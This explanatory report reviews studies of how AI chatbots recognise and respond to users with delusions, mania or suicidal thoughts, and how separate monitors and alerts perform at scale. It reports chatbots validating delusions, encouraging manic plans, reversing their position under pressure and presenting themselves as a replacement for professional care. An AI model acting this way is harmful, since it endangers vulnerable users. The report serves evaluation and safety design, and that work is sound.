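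Individual case reports provide more detail but have the same difficulty establishing cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot appeared to support delusional beliefs and contradict medical advice. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, not the main cause of the illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they do. It also notes that some patients tell their clinicians that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. These clinicians can judge independently but lack some of the evidence.

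### Newer models drift less

One reply to the argument is that a model can depend on a conversation without agreeing with the user. A doctor also bases every answer on what the patient has said, and can conclude from this that the patient is delusional. Step 2 is true of every model that replies, but whether step 3 follows depends on how the company trained the model.

The evidence largely supports this reply. In the SIM-VAIL tests, newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, although Grok was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on the ten-point scale, almost the lowest possible score. Because another version of Claude had done the scoring, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Sonnet's average rose to 1.9, still better than any other chatbot's score in the original test.

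A larger evaluation found a similar improvement. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. The rates for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 were between 69% and 82%.

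Companies can therefore reduce drift, and in some models they have reduced it a great deal. But a user rarely knows whether their chatbot is nearer 2% or 36%. Transluce also found that many of the remaining problems arose when models treated a user's situation as a practical task. Rosa asks only for practical help, so a model could resist every delusion put to it directly and still write her resignation letter.

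### Relatives can come to share a delusion

People are not fully independent either. Psychiatrists use the term folie à deux when two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other, as Dohnány and colleagues explain. Someone who lives with Rosa might catch her excitement, invest in the company and encourage her to resign. The first step of the argument therefore describes an advantage that outside observers often, but not always, have.

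Even so, a relative's agreement differs from a chatbot's. Dohnány and colleagues point out that chatbots reverse their position too readily when a user challenges them, and that a dissatisfied user can give a chatbot new instructions or start a fresh conversation. Rosa can't do either with Imran. He also keeps seeing evidence against her account, such as the bank statements, and can talk to people who have never heard of the company.

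Relatives can notice a change in someone without taking a position on what that person believes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought that coded messages were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His parents reported that he had become more secretive and avoidant. They could see this change regardless of what he and the chatbot were writing to each other.

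There seem to be no figures on how often relatives come to share a delusion, so we can't tell whether they do so more often than chatbots. But a person usually has several relatives, friends and colleagues, and one of them can doubt what another has accepted. A user talking to one chatbot gets no second opinion within the conversation.

### A monitor can judge afresh

The third step of the argument applies to the model that is replying to Rosa, but a company can add a separate monitor that does not reply to her. The monitor has not praised her plan and does not have to help with her next request. It can apply the same criteria to message 900 as to message 1.

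The studies offer some evidence that this works. In SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval, a separate language model read the conversations and identified concerning replies that chatbots had just produced. Shimgekar and colleagues went further by using a program's score to change how the chatbot replied. That program read only the simulated user's latest message, so the chatbot's earlier replies could not influence it directly. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, in which a monitor detects the first signs of escalation and triggers a safer version of the reply before the user sees it.

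A monitor can still make its own mistakes. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* used a language model to check conversations from Replika, a companion app, and the model flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming to have a body. Many of these contained role-play narration, such as a character giving someone a hug, which the model may have taken literally. A monitor built on the same model as the chatbot might also miss some of the same things. If it reads the whole conversation, the chatbot's earlier agreement could make a strange belief look more reasonable. A company could test for this by giving the monitor only the user's messages and checking whether its assessment changes.

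A well-designed monitor can therefore judge the conversation with much of the independence that the replying model may lose. But it has no independent evidence, because it reads the same text, and Rosa has never mentioned the parcels or the fast drives there.

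## How well models recognise risk in tests

A separate monitor can help Rosa only if it recognises the danger in what she types. Researchers rarely have real conversations where they know who was at risk, so most of them test chatbots and monitors on simulated users. In these tests, the best recent models recognise nearly every open disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but they are less consistent in asking how serious the danger is and in what they do next. Researchers have tested them much less on psychosis, mania and eating disorders.

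### How a test works

Test designers have to decide who plays the user, how openly that user discloses the danger, who sets the correct answer and what counts as a pass. The mental health company Spring Health faced these choices when it developed VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Its researchers then checked the test against clinicians' judgement (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*).

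Clinicians wrote profiles of ten simulated users, specifying each user's level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and how openly the user would talk about it. Three language models each played all ten users in conversations with the chatbots GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

The scoring covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with a direct question, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of what an AI should do. Each of the five is rated as best practice, suboptimal or having high potential for harm, and the worst fault decides the rating. Missing a risk is rated as having high potential for harm, while raising a false alarm is rated only as suboptimal.

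Six clinicians from Spring Health rated the conversations, with three rating each one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating. A reliable automated judge lets researchers repeat the test for every new model without asking clinicians to do the rating again.

These averages hide some large disagreements. Clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, and the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. When most clinicians saw high potential for harm, the automated judge agreed in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on which of four models was used. The clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote, and some said the users repeated themselves.

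### Recognising danger and handling it badly

In the VERA-MH results, the chatbots noticed that something was wrong but often did not ask the question that would have shown how serious it was. GPT-4o, as judge, gave 98 ratings of high potential for harm, none of them for failing to detect risk. Forty-five were for never checking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, a failure that occurred in half of all the conversations. Another 50 were for failures in guiding the user to human care, such as not naming a crisis service.

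Newer models show the same pattern in a much larger test. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 models in 125 configurations, each combining a model, its instructions and its reasoning setting. GPT-4o played 200 users in conversations of up to 20 turns. Of these users, 160 faced danger from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and the other 40 faced none. GPT-4o also did the scoring, after matching clinicians' agreed answers on 94.2% of items in a sample of 151 conversations.

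The average score for clinical judgement, which covers recognising a risk, was 99.8 out of 100. The average was 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means finding out how immediate the danger is, what is making it worse and what protects the person. Configurations ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 on exploring. Claude Fable 5 had the best score for the two combined, at 96.1. The average overall score was almost the same for low-risk users (96.8) and those at imminent risk (96.4).

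Neither instructions to behave like a therapist nor more reasoning reliably improved these scores. The therapist instructions raised the combined score of one small IBM model by 17.9 points but changed the scores of most strong models little. More reasoning lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons, and the average change across all 30 was a drop of about half a point. Some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the chatbot began planning for the user's safety. Vowels and colleagues did not penalise chatbots for steps they never reached, so the scores are weak evidence of how well chatbots handle those steps.

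*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that recognising risk and avoiding harm do not always go together. The study, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested general chatbots and companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, through the same public interfaces that ordinary users have. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages: suicidal thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning. The study comprised 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

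GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply matched the seriousness of the danger. It also checked for nine harmful behaviours, such as confirming a hopeless belief or offering the chatbot as a replacement for professional care. The table's last column gives the share of conversations with at least five instances of these behaviours.

| Chatbot | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
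|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Replika and three Character.AI characters | 44–58% | 77–93% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 recognised the risk about equally often, but Grok was eight times as likely to behave harmfully throughout a conversation. The companion apps listened without judgement fairly often when users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, yet they rarely referred users to crisis help.

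Full recognition is a strict standard, because a chatbot that missed the danger in even one message about planning could get at most partial credit for the conversation. This may partly explain why full recognition fell at the planning stage, from 100% to 77% for Claude and from 62–88% to 17–28% for the Character.AI characters. GPT-5.4's labels also call for caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but Liao and colleagues don't report comparing the labels with human labels for the same conversations. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the chatbots it judged.

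### What chatbots do when a user declines help

Most tests give a chatbot credit for recommending a crisis line, but many people in crisis will decline the recommendation. To examine what happens next, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each began with an open disclosure of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to act that day. The scripted user then declined every recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, before changing the subject to medieval history.

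The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals.

A chatbot that stops recommending a crisis line may still recognise the risk. After a refusal, the four Claude models rarely mentioned outside help again, but they asked about the user's safety in almost every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 91% of its replies during the history questions.

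Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was getting in the way. A relative who asked might learn that the user was refusing because of a bad experience in hospital, or because they couldn't afford a therapist, and could then suggest something else. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (the correlation between persistence and this behaviour was −0.80).

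More serious disclosures had some effect. When users said they intended to act, chatbots persisted through 1.26 more refusals than when users had only a passive wish to be dead, and the odds that they would recommend help again after the change of subject were about ten times as high. But in all five pairs of consecutive versions that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer version persisted less than the older one.

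It is unclear whether this decline makes the chatbots less safe, because nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat itself. Someone who has refused a crisis line five times may leave if the chatbot mentions it again. The scripted users also had no history and refused in the same words each time, so the chatbots had little to respond to. The study does show that a test stopping after the first reply would have given all 17 chatbots nearly the same rating.

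### A monitor that reads every message

A company can also test a monitor separately from the chatbot. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested one developed at Sword Health, a digital health company where most of them work. A small, fast classifier reads each user message together with everything before it. If it detects danger, a reasoning model checks whether the danger is current or whether the user is exaggerating, using a metaphor or describing the past. If the reasoning model confirms the danger, the system gives the chatbot clinical instructions for its next reply.

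The researchers based 200 simulated users on Reddit posts and had them talk to GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the monitor. This produced 662 different transcripts, which five psychologists labelled as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. In the 400 conversations with the monitor, its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity was 85%.

Those figures describe whole conversations. For individual messages, sensitivity was only 57%, mostly because the monitor and the psychologists chose different moments. The psychologists considered 264 conversations dangerous. The monitor first flagged 146 of these at the same message as the psychologists, five earlier and 92 later, and it never flagged the other 21. In 55 conversations it was at least two messages late, which could matter if the user was about to act. The psychologists also often disagreed with each other about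 timing. When at least two of them saw danger in a conversation, they placed its start at the same message 61% of the time.

The monitor improved the chatbots' replies to danger. The estimated chance that psychologists would consider a reply appropriate rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen. The weaker chatbot gained much more, so a good monitor may matter most in products built on cheaper models. But Areias and colleagues judged replies only in conversations that contained danger. They did not examine how the clinical instructions affected the roughly 15% of safe conversations that the monitor flagged by mistake.

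### Open and indirect disclosure

The near-perfect results depend partly on how plainly the simulated users speak. Every conversation in the study of declined help began with an explicit statement, the easiest kind of disclosure to recognise. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered single questions about suicide. The chatbots responded fairly consistently when the risk was very high or very low, but their responses varied when it was in between.

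Bentley and colleagues tried to build this difference into VERA-MH by making some users guarded and others open. But clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level of disclosure only 36.5% of the time, barely more often than if they had picked among the three levels at random. Most mismatches were off by one level. The test therefore can't reliably show how much worse chatbots do with guarded users. The automated judge agreed with clinicians more closely when the user disclosed a lot, which hints that indirect conversations are harder to assess.

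The simulated users in K-Bench also varied in how they disclosed danger, and some revealed it gradually, which makes the near-perfect recognition scores encouraging. However, the designers gave each user a schedule for revealing information, so the scores do not show that a model can find danger that stays hidden.

An earlier test found a much wider gap. Common Sense Media, an American children's media nonprofit, worked with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Testers posed as teenagers with one of 13 conditions. All four chatbots generally responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide. They did much worse when signs appeared one at a time over a long conversation, a failure the testers called "missed breadcrumbs".

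In one example, a tester writing as a teenager described getting a large tattoo on impulse, struggling to concentrate and wanting to leave school because of a sudden "flash". Claude connected these signs, said they might indicate a mental health episode and urged the teenager to talk to a counsellor or parent. Meta AI responded to the same plan to leave school by calling the break manageable and asking where the teenager would go first.

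The report gives examples but not each chatbot's failure rate, so its results are not directly comparable with K-Bench's. Companies have since replaced all four models. The contrast between explicit and gradual signs still matters, because a relative who saw the tattoo, the poor concentration and the talk of leaving school would probably connect them.

### Psychosis, mania and eating disorders

The five 2026 studies so far in this section concentrated on suicide and self-harm, with some attention to violence, domestic abuse and substance misuse. None scored chatbots on recognising psychosis, mania or eating disorders, the conditions that families are most likely to notice before a chatbot does, as with Rosa's mania.

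In the November 2025 tests, a tester who had already described symptoms of psychosis told Gemini about a new tool for predicting the future and said that nobody else received its messages. Gemini asked what insights it provided and called the ability "unique and profound". ChatGPT treated a conversation about an imagined relationship with a celebrity as a relationship problem, although the tester had described hearing voices and expressed paranoid beliefs.

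The chatbots failed differently in tests involving eating disorders. When a tester mentioned vomiting after meals, Meta AI raised the possibility of disordered eating, but it switched to advice about digestion after the tester said it was just an upset stomach. Claude made a similar mistake with another tester, treating pain after eating as a purely medical problem. Either chatbot could have considered both explanations, as a worried parent might.

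SIM-VAIL, DelusionEval and Transluce's simulated conversations provide more recent evidence on psychosis and mania. They mainly measure whether a chatbot encourages a delusion or a manic plan. A chatbot can pass by answering in a neutral tone without recognising that the user is ill, so a low rate of encouragement does not show that chatbots recognise the illness.

Therapy apps do not necessarily perform better. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps, covering the same range of conditions. Wysa, one of the most popular, received the worst rating, "unacceptable", partly because it failed to recognise signs of psychiatric emergencies. Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores during testing and received no rating.

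The two apps that did better, Alongside and Sonar, are for schools, and both employ people to oversee the AI. In simulated crises, a trained person from each phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. This shows that an app as a whole can respond well, but not that the AI itself was better at recognising subtle signs.

### Companies' own scores

AI companies also publish results from tests they design themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 92% of its replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the August version. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share rose from 77% to 91%. These figures don't measure how often the model recognised a crisis.

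The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement in everyday use. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, which would have lowered the older model's score. The share of replies that broke the guidelines fell by 89% in the test, from 73% to 8%, but OpenAI estimated that it fell by 65% in real conversations about these problems. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found that it gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm.

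Clinicians who judged the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% mostly means that the model matches OpenAI's interpretation of good care. Another clinician could reasonably mark many of the replies differently.

Later results did not improve steadily. GPT-5.1 Instant, the next version of ChatGPT's faster model, scored 88% on the mental health test, down from its predecessor's 94%, according to its OpenAI system card (a report that a company publishes about a model's safety). The slower reasoning version improved from 47% to 68%. In August 2026, OpenAI listed mental health tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies, along with its first dedicated tests for users under 18. It then described GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when danger emerges from the wider context instead of an explicit request (OpenAI),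 but that comparison covers harmful requests in general, not only mental health.

Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm include clearly dangerous messages, harmless ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as indirect expressions of distress (Anthropic). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some replies about suicide and self-harm had worsened. It largely fixed this by changing the instructions the model receives on Claude's own website. The model may not receive those instructions when someone uses it through another company's app.

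Claude Fable 5 also had the best combined risk score in K-Bench, even though its maker found a decline on another test. The companies' tests also cover different problems. The mental health part of one Anthropic system card has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on psychosis or mania. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at a workshop that included AI companies broadly agreed that it is not enough for laboratories to measure their own systems against their own rubrics.

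### Where the correct answers come from

An independent test would still have to define the correct answer, and a small change in that definition can change the results substantially. The Sword Health study counted a conversation as dangerous if even one psychologist thought it was. When the researchers required a majority instead, the monitor's positive predictive value for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%, even though the monitor had flagged the same conversations. Its results for self-harm hardly changed, presumably because the psychologists agreed more about what self-harm risk looks like.

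Clinicians also disagree about how urgent a danger is. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk in 65.7% of comparisons, although they agreed far more often about whether a chatbot had responded well. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, particularly between "high" and "imminent", a distinction that could decide whether someone should call an ambulance.

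A more basic limit is that the people who decide the correct answers read the same text as the model. If psychologists label Rosa's conversation safe because she left out the worst signs, a monitor that also labels it safe is scored as correct.

A monitor's sensitivity can be much higher in a test based on clinicians' labels than among everyone at risk. Suppose that 100 users are at serious risk, and that 50 of them write something that would let a clinician recognise it. A monitor that finds 92% of those 50 finds 46 people. Its sensitivity is 92% in the test but 46% among all 100 users at risk. The test figure leaves out the other 50, who might include a man who uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets.

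VERA-MH gives a rough idea of this problem because its designers assigned each simulated user a risk level before the conversation began. In about a quarter of their ratings, clinicians who read the conversations put the risk below the assigned level. The user's messages may not have revealed the danger, as can happen with a real person, or the model playing the user may have acted the part too mildly. The test can't show which explanation is right, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation to check.

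Evidence that simulated users write like real ones has a similar gap. Vowels and colleagues found that the language of their simulated users overlapped substantially with that of people talking to a mental health chatbot called Amanda. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison couldn't show whether the simulated users wrote like people in a crisis.

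None of the tests in this section compared a model's flags with what later happened to real users or what their relatives had noticed. Vowels and colleagues state that K-Bench measures how a chatbot responds to danger a user has expressed, not whether it can predict a later suicide attempt. They also cite research in which clinicians' estimates predicted later attempts better than chance, but with low sensitivity and low positive predictive value. A model's agreement with clinicians is therefore a poor substitute for data on what happened to users.

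Bedi and colleagues could check their interviews against later outcomes because they knew which young people went on to develop psychosis. A comparable study of chatbots could recruit people with bipolar disorder who agree to share their conversations, and ask a partner or relative of each participant to report weekly on the participant's sleep, spending and behaviour. Researchers could then see whether a monitor flagged a conversation before the partner or relative became worried, afterwards or not at all.

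## False alarms when serious risk is rare

A study like that would start with people who already have a diagnosis, so it would probably record several episodes. A company that scans all its users is looking for something much rarer. Even a very accurate monitor for people about to come to serious harm will be wrong most of the times it flags someone. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. A user can skip past an unneeded helpline number in a few seconds, but a needless message to their mother could do lasting damage.

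### How many users show signs

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who, in a given week, show each sign in the table. The last column applies those shares to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later, so it is only a rough guide.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Users per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
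| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI has since released its first report on teen use.

Detection errors can distort the estimates themselves. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users would report a rate of 0.05% even if nobody was ill. Errors of that size could account for most of the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania, and the post does not explain whether OpenAI corrected for them. The company does acknowledge that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of dangerous conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even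 a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Eleven wrong flags for every right one

Suppose that one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is heading for serious harm in a given week, and that a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity scans everyone. All of these figures are illustrative except the number of users.

- 90,000 users are at risk. The monitor flags 81,000 of them and misses 9,000.
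- About 899.9 million users are not at risk. The monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 900,000.
- Of the 981,000 flags, 81,000 are right, so positive predictive value is about 8%.

The assumed base rate is plausible if "serious harm" includes suicide attempts. In recent years, the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health has found that about 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide each year, or roughly one in 9,000 each week. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and their rate may be higher or lower.

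If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, 981,000 flags take about 82,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 2,000 people. The table shows how the results change with the monitor's specificity and with what it is meant to detect, keeping sensitivity at 90%.

| What the monitor looks for | Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value | Reviewers needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
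| Serious harm this week | 99% | 81,000 | 9 million | 0.9% | 18,900 |
| Serious harm this week | 99.9% | 81,000 | 900,000 | 8% | 2,000 |
| Serious harm this week | 99.99% | 81,000 | 90,000 | 47% | 360 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 99.9% | 567,000 | 899,000 | 39% | 3,100 |
| Talk of suicidal plans or intent | 99.9% | 1.2 million | 899,000 | 57% | 4,400 |

Changing the target from "will come to serious harm" to "talks of suicide" raises positive predictive value from 8% to 57%, although the monitor makes almost as many mistakes. In a given week, far more people talk of suicide than come to serious harm, so a larger share of the flags is correct. But a correct flag now shows only that someone has talked of suicide. Even if all 90,000 people heading for serious harm were among those who talk of suicide, and the monitor found 90% of them, they would account for only about 4% of the flags.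 The company would also need more than twice as many reviewers.

At an error rate of 0.1% a week, about 5% of users who were never at risk, or some 46 million people, would receive at least one false alarm in a year if each week's mistakes fell on people at random. But real mistakes are unlikely to be random, because the monitor would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as horror writers and palliative care nurses. Fewer people would then receive false alarms, and some would receive dozens.

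### How much reviewers can read

The estimate of 2,000 reviewers leaves out holidays, training and second opinions. Five minutes is also very little time to review a long conversation. The longest conversation in the logs Moore and colleagues collected had 5,067 messages. A reviewer who read only the last few would miss the context that makes human review worthwhile.

OpenAI's review team appears to have been far smaller than that. Pulitzer Center describes the group's task as trawling through millions of ChatGPT messages. A company can reduce the load by sending fewer kinds of conversation to human reviewers. In August 2025 OpenAI described a small team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, but it did not describe a similar route for users who might harm themselves. Since then, reviewers have also received some cases of possible self-harm through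 its trusted contact feature.

Reviewers can also become less accurate when most of what they see is harmless. Doctors have this problem with hospital software that warns them about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the study. They were right to override many of them, but a doctor who dismisses most alerts can easily dismiss an important one. A reviewer who sees eleven harmless conversations for each dangerous one can make the same mistake.

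### What decades of suicide prediction found

Researchers trying to predict suicide faced the base-rate problem long before chatbots existed. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research. The risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that period. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time, and on average they followed people for nearly ten years. They therefore provide little evidence about combinations of signs or about risk over the next few days, which matter most for a chatbot.

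Later researchers combined many factors in statistical models. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 such models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models ranked people well. At least 80% of the time, a typical model would give a higher score to a person who went on to attempt or die by suicide than to one who did not. Yet for deaths by suicide, most models had a positive predictive value of 1% or less. Suicide is so rare that a model can rank people well and still be wrong about nearly everyone it scores as high risk.

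Machine learning has not solved this problem. The 2025 meta-analysis of 53 studies found a positive predictive value of 0.1% where these outcomes are rare, and concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should receive treatment. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at that rate, about 1,560 of them die each week. The imaginary monitor with 99.9% specificity would flag about 1,400 of these people along with 900,000 others, so about one flag in 640 would be correct.

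A prediction with low positive predictive value can still be useful. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model to find the 0.1% of its patients at highest predicted risk, then asks clinicians to contact them and review their care. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) found that patients in this programme, REACH VET, attended more appointments and had fewer documented suicide attempts than expected without it, but found no effect on deaths. They did not assign patients to the programme at random, so other differences may explain part of the result. Most of the patients would never have attempted suicide, but a call from their own clinic probably did them little harm.

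### Whether language models have changed the picture

Language models can use a whole conversation to work out that "I'm dead" refers to a lost game, so they should have higher specificity than software that searches for keywords. There is not yet evidence that they forecast suicide any better than older methods, because the tests described earlier compared their judgements with clinicians' labels instead of with what later happened to users.

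Published error rates are far too high for a company to scan everyone and act on each flag, even when the task is only to describe a person's current state. Sword Health's monitor had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. If it performed the same way when checking all of ChatGPT's users for talk of suicide, it would raise about 135 million false alarms a week, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. It would probably do better in practice, because the simulated users in its test were based on Reddit posts, whereas most ChatGPT users ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets, which are much easier to recognise as safe.

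The tests are also too small to establish the specificity a company needs. K-Bench included 40 simulated users who faced no danger. Even if a model raised no false alarms in that group, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A test could show that the rate was below 0.1% only if it included about 3,000 safe users and the model raised no false alarms. Those users would also have to resemble the company's real ones, including people who write crime fiction or work in hospices.

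Unlike older risk scores, a chatbot can ask the user a question straight away. Suppose it follows up all 981,000 flags by asking what the user meant and whether they are safe. Suppose also that the answers confirm the danger for 80% of the users who are really at risk and rule out 90% of the false alarms.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the monitor's flag | 81,000 | 900,000 | 8% |
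| After the question | 64,800 | 90,000 | 42% |

The hypothetical follow-up question removes 810,000 false alarms, but it also wrongly rules out 16,200 people who needed help, lowering combined sensitivity from 90% to 72%. In practice, it could miss more people, because those in danger often deny suicidal thoughts when asked. A denial should therefore lower the estimated risk but not override strong evidence from earlier messages.

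The improvement depends on the question producing new evidence. A company could instead have a second model reread the same conversation, but if both models mistake a short story for a confession, the company pays for a second check that doesn't correct the error.

### How likely danger must be before acting

A flag with an 8% chance of being right may justify one action and not another. To work out which, let *p* be the probability that the user is in danger, *B* the benefit of acting when action is needed, and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't. On average, acting brings a benefit of *p* × *B* and a cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

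*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a needed action does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. The table applies the rule to three things a company can do. The units are invented, and only the ratios between the numbers matter.

| Action | Cost if needless | Benefit if needed | Act above |
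|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Send the conversation to a reviewer | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| Send an outside alert | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

With these values, a flag with an 8% chance of being right justifies the helpline number and the review, but not the outside alert. OpenAI's ChatGPT already routinely shows local crisis resources to users who may be at risk of self-harm. It also encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases.

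A review helps only if the reviewer can do something the company would not otherwise have done, such as sending or stopping an alert. If reviewers can only confirm that the chatbot should show a helpline number, the company has exposed a private conversation for almost no benefit.

An action that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another action may be better still. After the follow-up question, the chance of danger is 42%, so an outside alert passes its threshold of 33%. The alert has an average value of 0.42 × 1,000 − 0.58 × 500, or 130 units. A review has an average value of 0.42 × 400 − 0.58 × 10, or about 162 units. On these numbers, the company should have someone read the conversation before it tells anyone else.

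The probability must also refer to the danger that the action addresses. A helpline number can help anyone who is having suicidal thoughts, so the 57% figure for talk of suicide is relevant. An outside alert is harder to justify unless serious harm is likely soon. A company that used the 57% figure to justify an alert would be mistaking how often the monitor correctly recognises suicidal talk for how often that talk leads to harm.

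*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients in the US* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated thresholds of this kind by comparing the cost of two treatments with the suicide attempts they might prevent. Keeping in regular contact with flagged patients was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of them would otherwise attempt suicide within the period studied. The threshold was 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more. These thresholds are low because both treatments are fairly safe and may benefit patients who would never have attempted suicide. They do not apply to alerting a relative, which can do more harm.

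A company can also set its threshold for outside alerts so high that it avoids false alarms but fails people who needed an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, no parental alert arrived even after up to an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. These tests cannot show whether the monitor missed the statements or the company had set a high threshold for contacting parents. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the monitor flagged and what reviewers did with them.

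### What a needless action costs

Asking someone directly about suicide does little harm, though people sometimes worry that it will give the person the idea. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Researchers and clinicians asked the questions in those studies, and a chatbot that asks in every reply could still annoy people or drive them away.

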